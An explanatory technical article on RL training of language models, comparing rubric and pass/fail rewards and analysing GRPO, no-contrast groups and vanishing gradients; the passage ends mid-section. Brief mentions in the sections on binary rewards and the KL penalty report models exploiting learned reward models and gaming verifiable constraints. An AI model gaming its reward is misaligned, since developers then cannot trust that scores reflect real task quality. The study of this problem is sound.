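# Rubric rewards and pass/fail rewards in reinforcement learning for open-ended outputs

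## What are a pass/fail reward and a rubric reward, and how does either train a model?

In reinforcement learning for a large language model, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This requires only a way to score answers, not the example answers that a model imitates in supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to adjust a language model.

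A pass/fail reward, the simplest kind, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it has a strong record where answers are easy to check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model on mathematics, coding and logic problems with rewards that simple rules could compute. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Much of what people ask of language models is harder to check this way, such as medical advice or a travel plan with seven conditions. Many researchers now use rubrics for these requests. A rubric is a list of written criteria that can be used to give an answer a graded score. Whether the grading helps depends largely on how the training algorithm uses the scores.

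### One question and the answers to it

For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 20,000 medical prompts. In one, a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is too acidic), with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dose), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection has its own risks.

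Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and draws an answer from that distribution. Researchers call the model the policy, and the version that enters reinforcement learning the base policy. Each answer drawn during training is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. Gunjal and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, and drew 16 rollouts per prompt. A second language model, gpt-4o-mini, served as the judge, reading each answer and giving the verdicts used to set the reward.

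### The pass/fail reward

A binary reward requires a test that an answer either passes or fails. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual tests. A program can compare the final answer with a known solution, run generated code against unit tests, or check a formatting rule. When there is no known solution, a judge can decide whether the answer is correct.

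DeepSeek-AI had its model put final answers in a specified format, such as a box, so that a script could check them, and ran competition code against predefined test cases. It also added an equally weighted format reward for putting reasoning inside designated tags, so the total reward was not strictly pass/fail. For these problems it avoided learned reward models (neural networks trained to predict a quality score) because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs.

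The bicarbonate question could also have a binary reward of 1 if the answer recommends about 150 mEq and 0 if it does not. This test would pass an answer that gives the right dose without a reason, and fail one that explains the danger of overcorrection well but suggests 200 mEq. An arithmetic problem has one correct result to check answers against. Open-ended tasks have no such result, and Gunjal and colleagues stress that both objective and subjective criteria count in them. The designer therefore has to choose what counts as a pass, and a different choice would train a different model. For helpfulness on general requests, DeepSeek-AI used a learned reward model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, instead of a pass/fail test.

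### The rubric reward

The term rubric comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric for language models as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs". They add that the criteria should be separable and that an evaluator should be able to check each one independently. In the finest-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, so the judge decides only whether the answer meets it, not how well.

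For the bicarbonate question, the rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' data has seven criteria. Two are essential: the answer must apply the dosing formula, and it must recommend about 150 mEq. Three are important: it should justify the partial correction, show the calculation step by step, and use the patient's own values. An optional criterion concerns what the base deficit indicates, and a "pitfall" criterion covers answers that prescribe the full amount without mentioning the risks of overcorrection. Write $c_j$ for the judge's verdict on criterion $j$ (1 if the answer meets it, 0 if not) and $w_j$ for the weight of that criterion. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

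$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with seven criteria and prompts with twenty. When they use this formula, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. The seven weights here add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 150 mEq, explains why the correction should be partial and warns about overcorrection, but shows no calculation, earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.6, for a reward of 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49.

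The published example gives the pitfall a weight of −1, but for training the team words pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so avoiding a pitfall adds to the score. With the example's original weights, an answer that met every good criterion and avoided the pitfall would score 22/21, more than full marks. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prevents this by requiring every weight to be nonnegative.

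A pass/fail reward fits the same formula. If $k=1$, $w_1=1$, and $c_1$ is the result of the exact match or the test run, the fraction reduces to $r=c_1$. As Gunjal and colleagues point out, a pass/fail verifier is a rubric with one criterion. One training algorithm can therefore take either reward without modification, so any difference in what the model learns has to come from the reward values.

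### One training step

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect, and then credits each answer with the difference between its reward and that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its estimate.

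A step begins with a prompt and $G$ rollouts from the current policy. The scoring procedure gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantage of each rollout:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the bicarbonate question and only one recommends about 150 mEq. Under the binary reward the group has one 1 and seven 0s. The mean is 0.125. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}$, or about 0.331. The passing answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each failing answer gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. (These figures divide the squared deviations by $G$, as *expo* (2026) does. Software that divides by $G-1$ would give 2.47 and −0.35.)

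Mroueh derives the general case, in which a fraction $p$ of the answers pass. Each pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each fail has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Training therefore strongly reinforces a pass when passes are rare, and strongly penalizes a fail when fails are rare. At $p=0$ or $p=1$ all the rewards are the same, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

The same arithmetic applies to the rubric reward. The table describes what each of the eight imagined answers contains and scores it with both the pass/fail reward and the rubric reward, using the category weights above.

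| Answers in the group | Binary reward | Advantage | Rubric reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommends 150 mEq, gives the reason and a warning, shows no calculation | 1 | +2.65 | 0.49 | +1.60 |
| Three apply the formula to the patient's values and recommend all 780 mEq | 0 | −0.38 | 0.32 | +0.36 |
| Two argue for a cautious partial dose and warn of the risks, but name no figure | 0 | −0.38 | 0.30 | +0.22 |
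| Two explain what the base deficit indicates and stop there | 0 | −0.38 | 0.06 | −1.57 |

The binary reward gives the last seven answers the same score, while the rubric separates them. But a positive advantage means only that an answer scored above the group's mean. The three answers in the second row have a positive advantage even though they recommend the full calculated dose, which the reference answer advises against, because the two emptiest answers pull the mean down.

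The last part of the step changes the parameters. For each token of each answer, the algorithm computes the small parameter change that would make that token more probable, then scales the change by the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. *FIPO* (2026) observes that every token in an answer receives the same credit, whatever it contributed. In the passing answer, the words that state the dose and those in a polite opening sentence all have an advantage of +2.65.

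One batch of answers often serves for several updates. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the final update the policy had already moved away from the version that wrote them. GRPO tracks this with a ratio, $\rho_i$, the probability of answer $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The full objective, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) writes it, is

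$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. An answer with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen to $1+\varepsilon$ times its starting value, and an answer with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen to $1-\varepsilon$ times its starting value.

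### The pull towards a reference model

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the base policy. The reference model is separate from the sampling policy, which generated the group and changes throughout training. The divergence is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more.

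*DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model token by token, as $x-\log x-1$, where $x$ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy has raised it to 0.4, then $x=0.5$ and the penalty on that token is about 0.19 before it is multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$.

The penalty is meant to stop a policy trained on a flawed score from drifting into text that scores well but reads badly. *DeepSeekMath* presents it as the standard defence against over-optimizing a learned reward model. Rule-based rewards do not entirely remove the need for it. Mroueh cites earlier work by Lambert and colleagues in which policies gamed verifiable constraints when the penalty was weak.

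The strength of the KL penalty varies widely between training runs. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04. DeepSeek-AI later used 0.001 for *DeepSeek-R1* and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so in effect the penalty limited how fast the policy drifted more than how far it drifted in total. The objective in *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a method for rubric-based training, has no KL term. The penalty can only pull the policy back towards the reference, and it contains no information about which answers are good.

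### Written criteria and graded scores are separate choices

A developer designing a reward makes two decisions that are easy to confuse: whether to write down the criteria, and whether to combine the verdicts into a graded score or a single pass or fail.

A rubric can produce a pass/fail reward, as it does in *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark and training method for following complicated instructions. One of its sample rubrics, for a request for hikes in the Ozarks, has seven criteria, including how many hikes to list, how to order them, and how to format the times. The sample response meets six and fails the one on headers, which are bold but lack the italics and underlining that the user asked for. *AdvancedIF* gives a reward of 1 only if an answer meets every criterion, so this response would earn 0. If the reward were the share of criteria met, it would earn 6/7, or 0.86. *Rubrics to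 Tokens* describes both rules. All-or-nothing scoring multiplies the verdicts together, so the reward is binary however many criteria there are, while graded scoring averages them. The term "rubric reward" refers to the graded kind.

A judge can also give a graded score without written criteria. As a baseline, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge only the prompt and the answer, had it rate the answer from 1 to 10, and rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. If a judge instead says only whether an answer is correct, without written criteria, the reward is pass/fail.

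Specialists mix these up too. The introduction to *Rubrics to Tokens* lists Gunjal and colleagues' method among strict binary rewards that require an answer to meet every constraint, although the formula in their paper, *Rubrics as Rewards*, is a weighted average. The difference matters when interpreting experiments. If a model trained "with a rubric" beats one trained without, the gain may come from the written criteria, which can help the judge grade accurately, or from the partial credit. Separating the two effects requires a comparison that holds either the criteria or the partial credit fixed.

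## Why does a group of equally scored answers teach the model nothing?

Suppose that none of the eight answers to the bicarbonate question had recommended about 150 mEq. Some would still have been more useful than others, but the pass/fail test would have scored all eight as 0, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. The proof that equal rewards give zero advantages takes two lines. If every rollout receives the same reward $c$, then

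$$\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)=\frac{Gc}{G}=c$$

$$r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)=c-c=0\quad\text{for every } i$$

Any value of $c$ gives the same result, so eight rubric rewards of 0.49 are as useless as eight zeros or eight ones. The standard deviation is also 0, which turns the advantage formula into 0/0. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) includes a small constant in the denominator, which makes the fraction 0. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to 0 directly, which it describes as standard practice.

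An advantage of 0 removes the reward from the update, leaving only the KL penalty, if the run uses one. At the first step even the penalty has no effect, because the policy still equals the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a direct test on 190 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered each problem 512 times, and its answers to any given problem had either all passed or all failed. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update.

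In a run without the penalty, such a group contributes nothing. The model can still change during that step, because other prompts in the batch have their own groups and the optimizer carries over momentum from earlier updates. Generating and scoring the group still uses compute. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, adds that these groups reduce the effective batch size, which makes the gradient noisier.

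### The chance of a no-contrast group

A no-contrast group is one whose rollouts all receive the same reward. Under a binary reward this can happen in two ways. If each rollout passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $G$ pass with probability $p^G$ and all $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

$$P(\text{no contrast})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

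The second term is 1 minus pass@G, where pass@G is the chance that at least one of $G$ answers passes. The table gives the sum for four success probabilities and three group sizes.

| Success probability $p$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.185 |
| 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.851 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.984 |

If the model answers a prompt correctly one time in ten, all the answers get the same score in 43% of groups of eight. In nearly all of those groups every answer fails, since the chance of eight passes is one in a hundred million. Larger groups help a lot when the pass rate $p$ is 0.1 but hardly at all when it is 0.001.

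*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) calculates the success probability below which most groups show no contrast. The probability that a group of $G$ answers shows no contrast, $p^G+(1-p)^G$, falls steadily from 1 at $p=0$ to $2^{1-G}$ at $p=0.5$, so for any group of three or more it crosses one half exactly once in that range. This threshold is about 0.159 for groups of four, 0.083 for eight, 0.042 for sixteen and 0.021 for thirty-two. When $p$ is small, $p^G$ is negligible, so the threshold is where $(1-p)^G\approx\tfrac12$, or roughly $p\approx 0.69/G$. Doubling the group therefore only halves the threshold. At $p=0.001$, a group would need about 693 answers to have an even chance of containing a pass. The formula is symmetric around $p=0.5$, so at $G=8$, prompts that the model passes more than 91.7% of the time also yield mostly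 no-contrast groups.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which holds when each one is sampled separately. *QuasiMoTTo* draws correlated answers, chosen to cover more of the range of answers the model can give. Its training runs had consistently fewer groups of equally scored answers than runs with independent sampling.

### Why the average success rate is misleading

Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so applying the formula to their average success probability can underestimate how many groups have no contrast. Suppose the model passes one prompt 1% of the time and another 49% of the time, and answers each in groups of eight. The first prompt yields no contrast in 92.3% of its groups and the second in 0.8%, for an average of 46.5%. Applying the formula to their average success probability of 0.25 gives only 10%.

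The error always runs in this direction. Plotted against $p$, the formula makes a U shape, with a value of 1 at both ends and a low point in the middle. Its second derivative, $G(G-1)[p^{G-2}+(1-p)^{G-2}]$, is never negative, so a straight line joining two points on the curve lies above the curve. Averaging the rates of two prompts gives a point on that line, while putting their average $p$ into the formula gives a point on the curve below it. Jensen's inequality extends this from two prompts to any number:

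$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_x^G+(1-p_x)^G\big]\ \ge\ \bar p^{\,G}+(1-\bar p)^G$$

Here $p_x$ is the success probability on prompt $x$ and $\bar p$ is its average over prompts. The two sides are equal only if every prompt is equally hard.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, apply the inequality to Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With an average success rate of 0.325, the formula predicts that 56% of groups of two will show no contrast. They report 90%, which is probably too high. By their count, the model failed every time on 57.5% of prompts and passed every time on 22.5%. If they estimated each prompt's success rate from two answers, the other 20% of prompts had one pass and one fail, and both the 0.325 and the 90% follow exactly. In that case, 80% of the pairs showed no contrast, which is still far above 56%. The reported figure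 is ten points higher because they put the estimated rate of one half back into the formula, which assigns a 50% chance of no contrast to pairs that had in fact split.

The inequality also limits the use of the 0.083 threshold, which Aphale and Liu compare with a model's average pass rate on 40 programming problems. One version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 0.351, well above the threshold, and they calculate that 3.2% of its groups of eight would show no contrast. But they also report a pass@10 of 0.838 for the same version, so all ten answers failed about 16% of the time. Eight answers all fail at least as often as ten do, so the real share of groups with no contrast on those problems was at least 16%, five times the calculated share.

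### The gradient is small even with unlimited sampling

Passes are rare, so a run needs to sample more answers to find one. A deeper difficulty would remain even if sampling took no compute.

For an answer $y$, let $s(y)$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. Statisticians call this the score function, though it has nothing to do with the reward. Let $\mu_+$ be the average of $s$ over passing answers and $\mu_-$ the average over failing ones. The expected binary reward on a prompt is simply $p$, and a standard identity states that its gradient is the average of reward times $s$. Failing answers have a reward of 0, so

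$$\nabla p=\mathbb{E}[r\,s]=p\,\mu_+$$

The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of $s$ over all answers is zero, or $p\,\mu_++(1-p)\,\mu_-=0$. It follows that $\mu_+=(1-p)(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, and substituting this gives

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

The difference in brackets is the direction that favours passes over fails. The factor in front of it is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at $p=0.1$ and about 0.001 at $p=0.001$. If the score functions stay within a fixed bound, the gradient shrinks towards zero as passes become rare. The expression does not depend on the group size or the method of estimation.

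No-contrast groups are therefore consistent with the true gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the update from one group is the variance of its rewards times the difference between the average $s$ of its passing answers and that of its failing answers. Aphale and Liu calculate that the expected variance is $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, so the average update is $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient. Many groups contribute nothing and a few contribute a lot, and their average is correct but very small. A larger group mainly makes the estimate of this average less noisy. Changing the baseline does not make the average larger either. Nie and colleagues replace the group mean with a fixed reference so that no-contrast groups still produce an update, but the average update remains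 proportional to $\nabla p$ for any fixed reference.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved a more general result, for any reward between −1 and 1. If $V(x)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\ \le\ 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the network's raw outputs, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over everything the model might write. The level of the reward is absent from the bound. A prompt on which every likely answer earns a middling reward has as small a gradient as one on which every likely answer earns the minimum. Razin and colleagues prove a matching result for PPO, GRPO's predecessor, so the difficulty does not come from using group averages.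 They add that Adam, the usual optimizer, does not remove it. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and a prompt with a tiny gradient still has a tiny share of the total.

Their experiments tested the effect of small gradients separately from the effect of having too few samples. They used classification tasks with only a few possible labels, so they could calculate the exact gradient instead of estimating it from rollouts. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for a single label and −1 for all others, and for some examples the rewarded label was one the model had not learned to give. On these examples, reinforcement learning with exact gradients did not reach a high reward in any reasonable time, while supervised training on the same labels reached it quickly. The same happened with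 handwritten digits, small photographs and pairs of sentences. Because the gradients were exact, a lack of exploration cannot explain the result, though these networks were much smaller than a modern language model and had only a handful of outputs.

A policy with a single parameter shows how slow the climb can be. Let $p$ be a logistic function of the parameter $\theta$, so that $\mu_+-\mu_-=1$ and the true gradient is $p(1-p)$. If $\theta$ changes at a rate equal to this gradient, $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in about 13 units of time. The rise from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 95 units, and the rise from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about 905.

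### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Those times leave out the last step of GRPO's advantage formula, which divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ answers pass, $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick show that the size of a group's update is the difference between passes and fails multiplied by $\sigma^2$ without the division and by $\sigma$ with it.

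In a group of eight answers, $\sigma$ is 0.331 if one passes and 0.5 if four pass. Assuming the difference between passes and fails is the same in both groups, the update from the group with one pass is 44% as large as the update from the evenly split group without dividing by $\sigma$ (0.109 against 0.25), and 66% as large with it.

In very large groups, the average update becomes proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $p(1-p)$, which at $p=0.001$ is 0.032 instead of 0.001. The table repeats the one-parameter calculation for both rules.

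| Rise in success probability | Time without the division | Time with it, in very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 43 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 13 | 5 |

A different learning rate would rescale either column, so comparing rows is more useful. The first stage takes 68 times as long as the last without the division and 8 times as long with it. The division produces this speed-up by changing the objective. In the large-group limit, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. This function is steepest near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, so small gains on very hard and very easy prompts count for more than they do in the average success rate.

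Groups in practice are too small to get most of this benefit. Dividing by $\sigma$ does nothing for a group whose answers all score the same. When a group of eight has mixed scores, its $\sigma$ is at least 0.331, so the division can enlarge its update by a factor of at most 3.02, compared with 2 for an even split. At $p=0.001$, the average update from groups of eight is only about 8% of the large-group value, and the first stage in the table takes roughly 340 units instead of 43. Bay and Yearick calculate that at $p=0.05$, groups of eight achieve 54% of the large-group value, and reaching 95% takes 69 answers per prompt.

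Bay and Yearick also simulated 150 training steps on 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter, using groups of eight answers. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The size of the gap may differ in a language model, where all prompts share the same parameters.

Data from real training runs suggest a more modest effect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) follows individual prompts through runs with groups of eight. On average, hard prompts produced a usable group on 2.14 steps per run, and easy prompts on 5.26. When hard prompts contributed, the division scaled their updates by 2.84 on average, compared with 2.43 for easy ones. This 17% larger scale does not make up for hard prompts having 59% fewer contributing steps. Lack of contrast also did not fully explain slow learning. Of the 156 prompts in this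 analysis, 35 had at least as many contributing steps as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

### Rates in training runs

The contrast rate is the share of groups in which at least two rollouts receive different rewards. Liu and colleagues call it the "effective gradient ratio". A developer can read it from the training log for any kind of reward, without estimating $p$ for each prompt. It counts a group with one slightly different score the same as a group split evenly between passes and fails, so it does not measure how much there is to learn.

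Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, analysed the log of a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight answers. Of 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.77%) produced groups with no variation in reward. The model wrote more than 46 million tokens for these groups. The share of such steps rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% at the end.

Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four answers from one run of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, and in 69.25% of the groups all four answers received the same score. GSM8K is much easier than MATH, but four answers are more likely than eight to all receive the same score, so we can't tell from the two rates which run had the harder prompts.

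Some published rates are calculated rather than taken from a log. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a model with about a billion parameters solved 0.08% of GSM8K problems under one prompt format. It produced the required answer tags in 62.6% of its responses, but often with no real answer inside them. At that success rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would show no contrast, and a run of 6,400 groups would produce about 40 useful ones. Another prompt format raised the success rate to 18.3%, and the same calculation then gives a contrast rate of 80%. Both calculations use the average success rate, so by Jensen's inequality they give upper limits on the number of useful groups. The comparison still shows that prompt wording can determine whether the model has anything to learn from in a run.

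Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how many of 64 answers by Llama-3.1-8B were correct on each problem. When they drew groups of eight from those answers, the eight were all correct or all incorrect in 43% of cases.

| Source | Model and data | $G$ | No-contrast groups | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GRPO run on MATH | 8 | 58.8% | Training log |
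| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K | 4 | 69.3% | Training log |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B on Big-Math | 8 | 43% | Draws from stored answers, no training |
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* | 1B-scale model on GSM8K, poor prompt format | 8 | 99.4% | Average success rate |
| Aphale and Liu | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on test problems, after 200 training steps | 8 | 85% | Average success rate |

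On 11.2% of the Big-Math problems, all 64 answers had the same result. Some of these problems are probably very hard or very easy for the model but could still produce mixed results in a larger group. For example, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in a row. Bay and Yearick therefore go further than the data allow when they treat these as problems that no group size could help with.

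### All-fail and all-pass groups

All-fail and all-pass groups have the same effect on the policy but call for different responses. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate failures, with all-fail groups typical of hard prompts and all-pass groups typical of easy ones. After an all-pass group, the policy has little left to gain on that prompt as measured by the binary reward, though some of its correct answers may still contain redundant or flawed steps. A policy that fails every attempt has almost everything left to gain on the prompt but receives no guidance on how to improve.

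In the run that Nie and colleagues logged, 54.75% of groups were all-fail and 14.50% were all-pass, so most of the groups that gave no training signal came from prompts that the model could not yet solve. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and finds that the share of all-fail prompts correlates with lower performance (r = −0.86). This correlation does not establish that all-fail groups slow training, because a weaker model would produce more of them either way.

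The rise in the share of no-contrast groups in Yu and colleagues' log, from 53.6% to 61.8%, has the same ambiguity. The model could have mastered more of its prompts, or it could have stopped finding correct answers to the hard ones. Yu and colleagues identified no-contrast groups by a standard deviation of zero, which all-pass and all-fail groups share. They conclude that the model does not outgrow the problem with training, but in Bay and Yearick's simulation the no-contrast share rose towards 100% because the simulated policy had learned to pass nearly every prompt. Counting all-pass and all-fail groups separately would show which explanation fits Yu and colleagues' model.

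## Can a whole training run stay where the starting model was?

A no-contrast group wastes one prompt in one update. For a whole run to stall, most prompts have to produce no-contrast groups for most of training, and the policy has to learn very little from the remaining groups. A developer who says that training "did nothing" could mean any of four outcomes with different causes.

In the first outcome, no rollout ever passes, so the reward never affects an update. In the second, a small share of groups contain both passes and failures, and the policy improves slowly, perhaps too slowly to measure. In the third, the policy improves on prompts it could already sometimes pass, while its success rate on the hard prompts stays at zero. In the fourth, the policy ends up worse than the starting model.

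| Outcome | Contrast rate | Average reward | Success on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward anywhere | Zero throughout | Stays at zero | Stays at zero |
| Few contrasting prompts | Low | Rises slowly, if at all | Rises slowly, if at all |
| Gains on easy prompts only | Falls as the policy masters the easy prompts | Rises, then levels off | Stays at zero |
| Decline | Can be high at the start | Can rise before it falls | Falls |

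A developer can identify the first outcome from the training log alone. To tell the other three apart, they have to test the base and trained policies on the same held-out prompts and look at the results on the hard prompts separately.

### A task the model never solves

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, deliberately produced the first outcome with a path-finding puzzle. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, where several branches run out from a central node, and names the node at the end of one branch. The model has to write the path from the centre to that node and is rewarded only if the whole path is correct. The hard version has ten branches, each ten nodes long. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path in a run of up to 1,000 iterations with groups of five answers. The run used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO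 that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

A long series of failures doesn't prove that the success probability $p$ is exactly zero. If 100,000 answers to equally hard prompts all fail, $p$ is probably below 0.00003 (dividing three by the number of answers gives a 95% upper limit). So the line between the first outcome and the second depends partly on how many answers a developer can sample.

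Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three published methods that seemed suited to the problem. VinePPO samples three continuations from several points in an answer and credits each step with how much it changes the share of continuations that succeed. Progress Rewards works similarly, but a second model, the prover, writes the continuations. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one success among several answers, which should encourage variety. All three methods and Dr. GRPO solved an easy puzzle with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. On the hard puzzle, the success rate stayed at zero with all four, although the VinePPO and Progress Rewards runs lasted about five times as long as the others.

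VinePPO fails because it credits each step with the change in the success rate of continuations sampled before and after it, so if none succeed, the credit is zero. VinePPO and Progress Rewards score individual steps, but they derive every score from the same final pass or fail. A rubric could give two wrong paths different scores by checking whether each path starts at the centre, or whether each pair of neighbouring nodes in it is connected. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test that kind of reward, so their finding that dense rewards fail does not cover rubrics.

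Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether a stronger prover would help, using one that solved about 65% of the hard puzzles and another that solved about 85%. These provers gave a non-zero advantage to roughly 50% and 60% of the steps, respectively, so the training signal had plenty of variation. The policy still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were so unlike the policy that steps a prover could build on didn't help the policy.

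The model learned to solve the hard puzzles when half of the training prompts were replaced with easier ones that had five branches of five nodes. The algorithm and binary reward were unchanged. Two other kinds of easier puzzle did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model often explored only two branches before answering, but the hard puzzles have ten. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. In both of these runs, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. This is the third outcome, and someone looking only at the average reward could mistake it for partial success on the hard puzzles.

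A mixture of all four kinds of puzzle also worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which difficulty will transfer. The experiment tested one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh note that the approach still needs some problems that the model can already solve.

### A query rewriter with few useful groups

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that looks like the second outcome. The run trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions as search queries. A fixed retriever uses each query to find passages, and another fixed model answers the question from them. About 79,000 questions for training and 9,000 for evaluation came from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset. The policy wrote eight rewrites per question. The main measure,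 Recall@3, is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first three passages contains the answer.

The binary reward was 1 if a passage containing the answer appeared among the top $k$ results. A second reward, taken from earlier work called DeepRetrieval, gave scores in a few steps. The third was continuous:

$$R_{\text{retrieval}}=g\cdot\gamma_{\text{faith}}\cdot\gamma_{\text{form}}$$

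Here $g$ is higher when more passages contain the answer and when those passages are closer to the top. If only one of ten retrieved passages contains the answer, $g$ is 0.47 when that passage comes first and 0.16 when it comes seventh. The factor $\gamma_{\text{faith}}$ lies between 0.4 and 1 and falls when the rewrite drops words or names from the question. The factor $\gamma_{\text{form}}$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and falls when the query is malformed.

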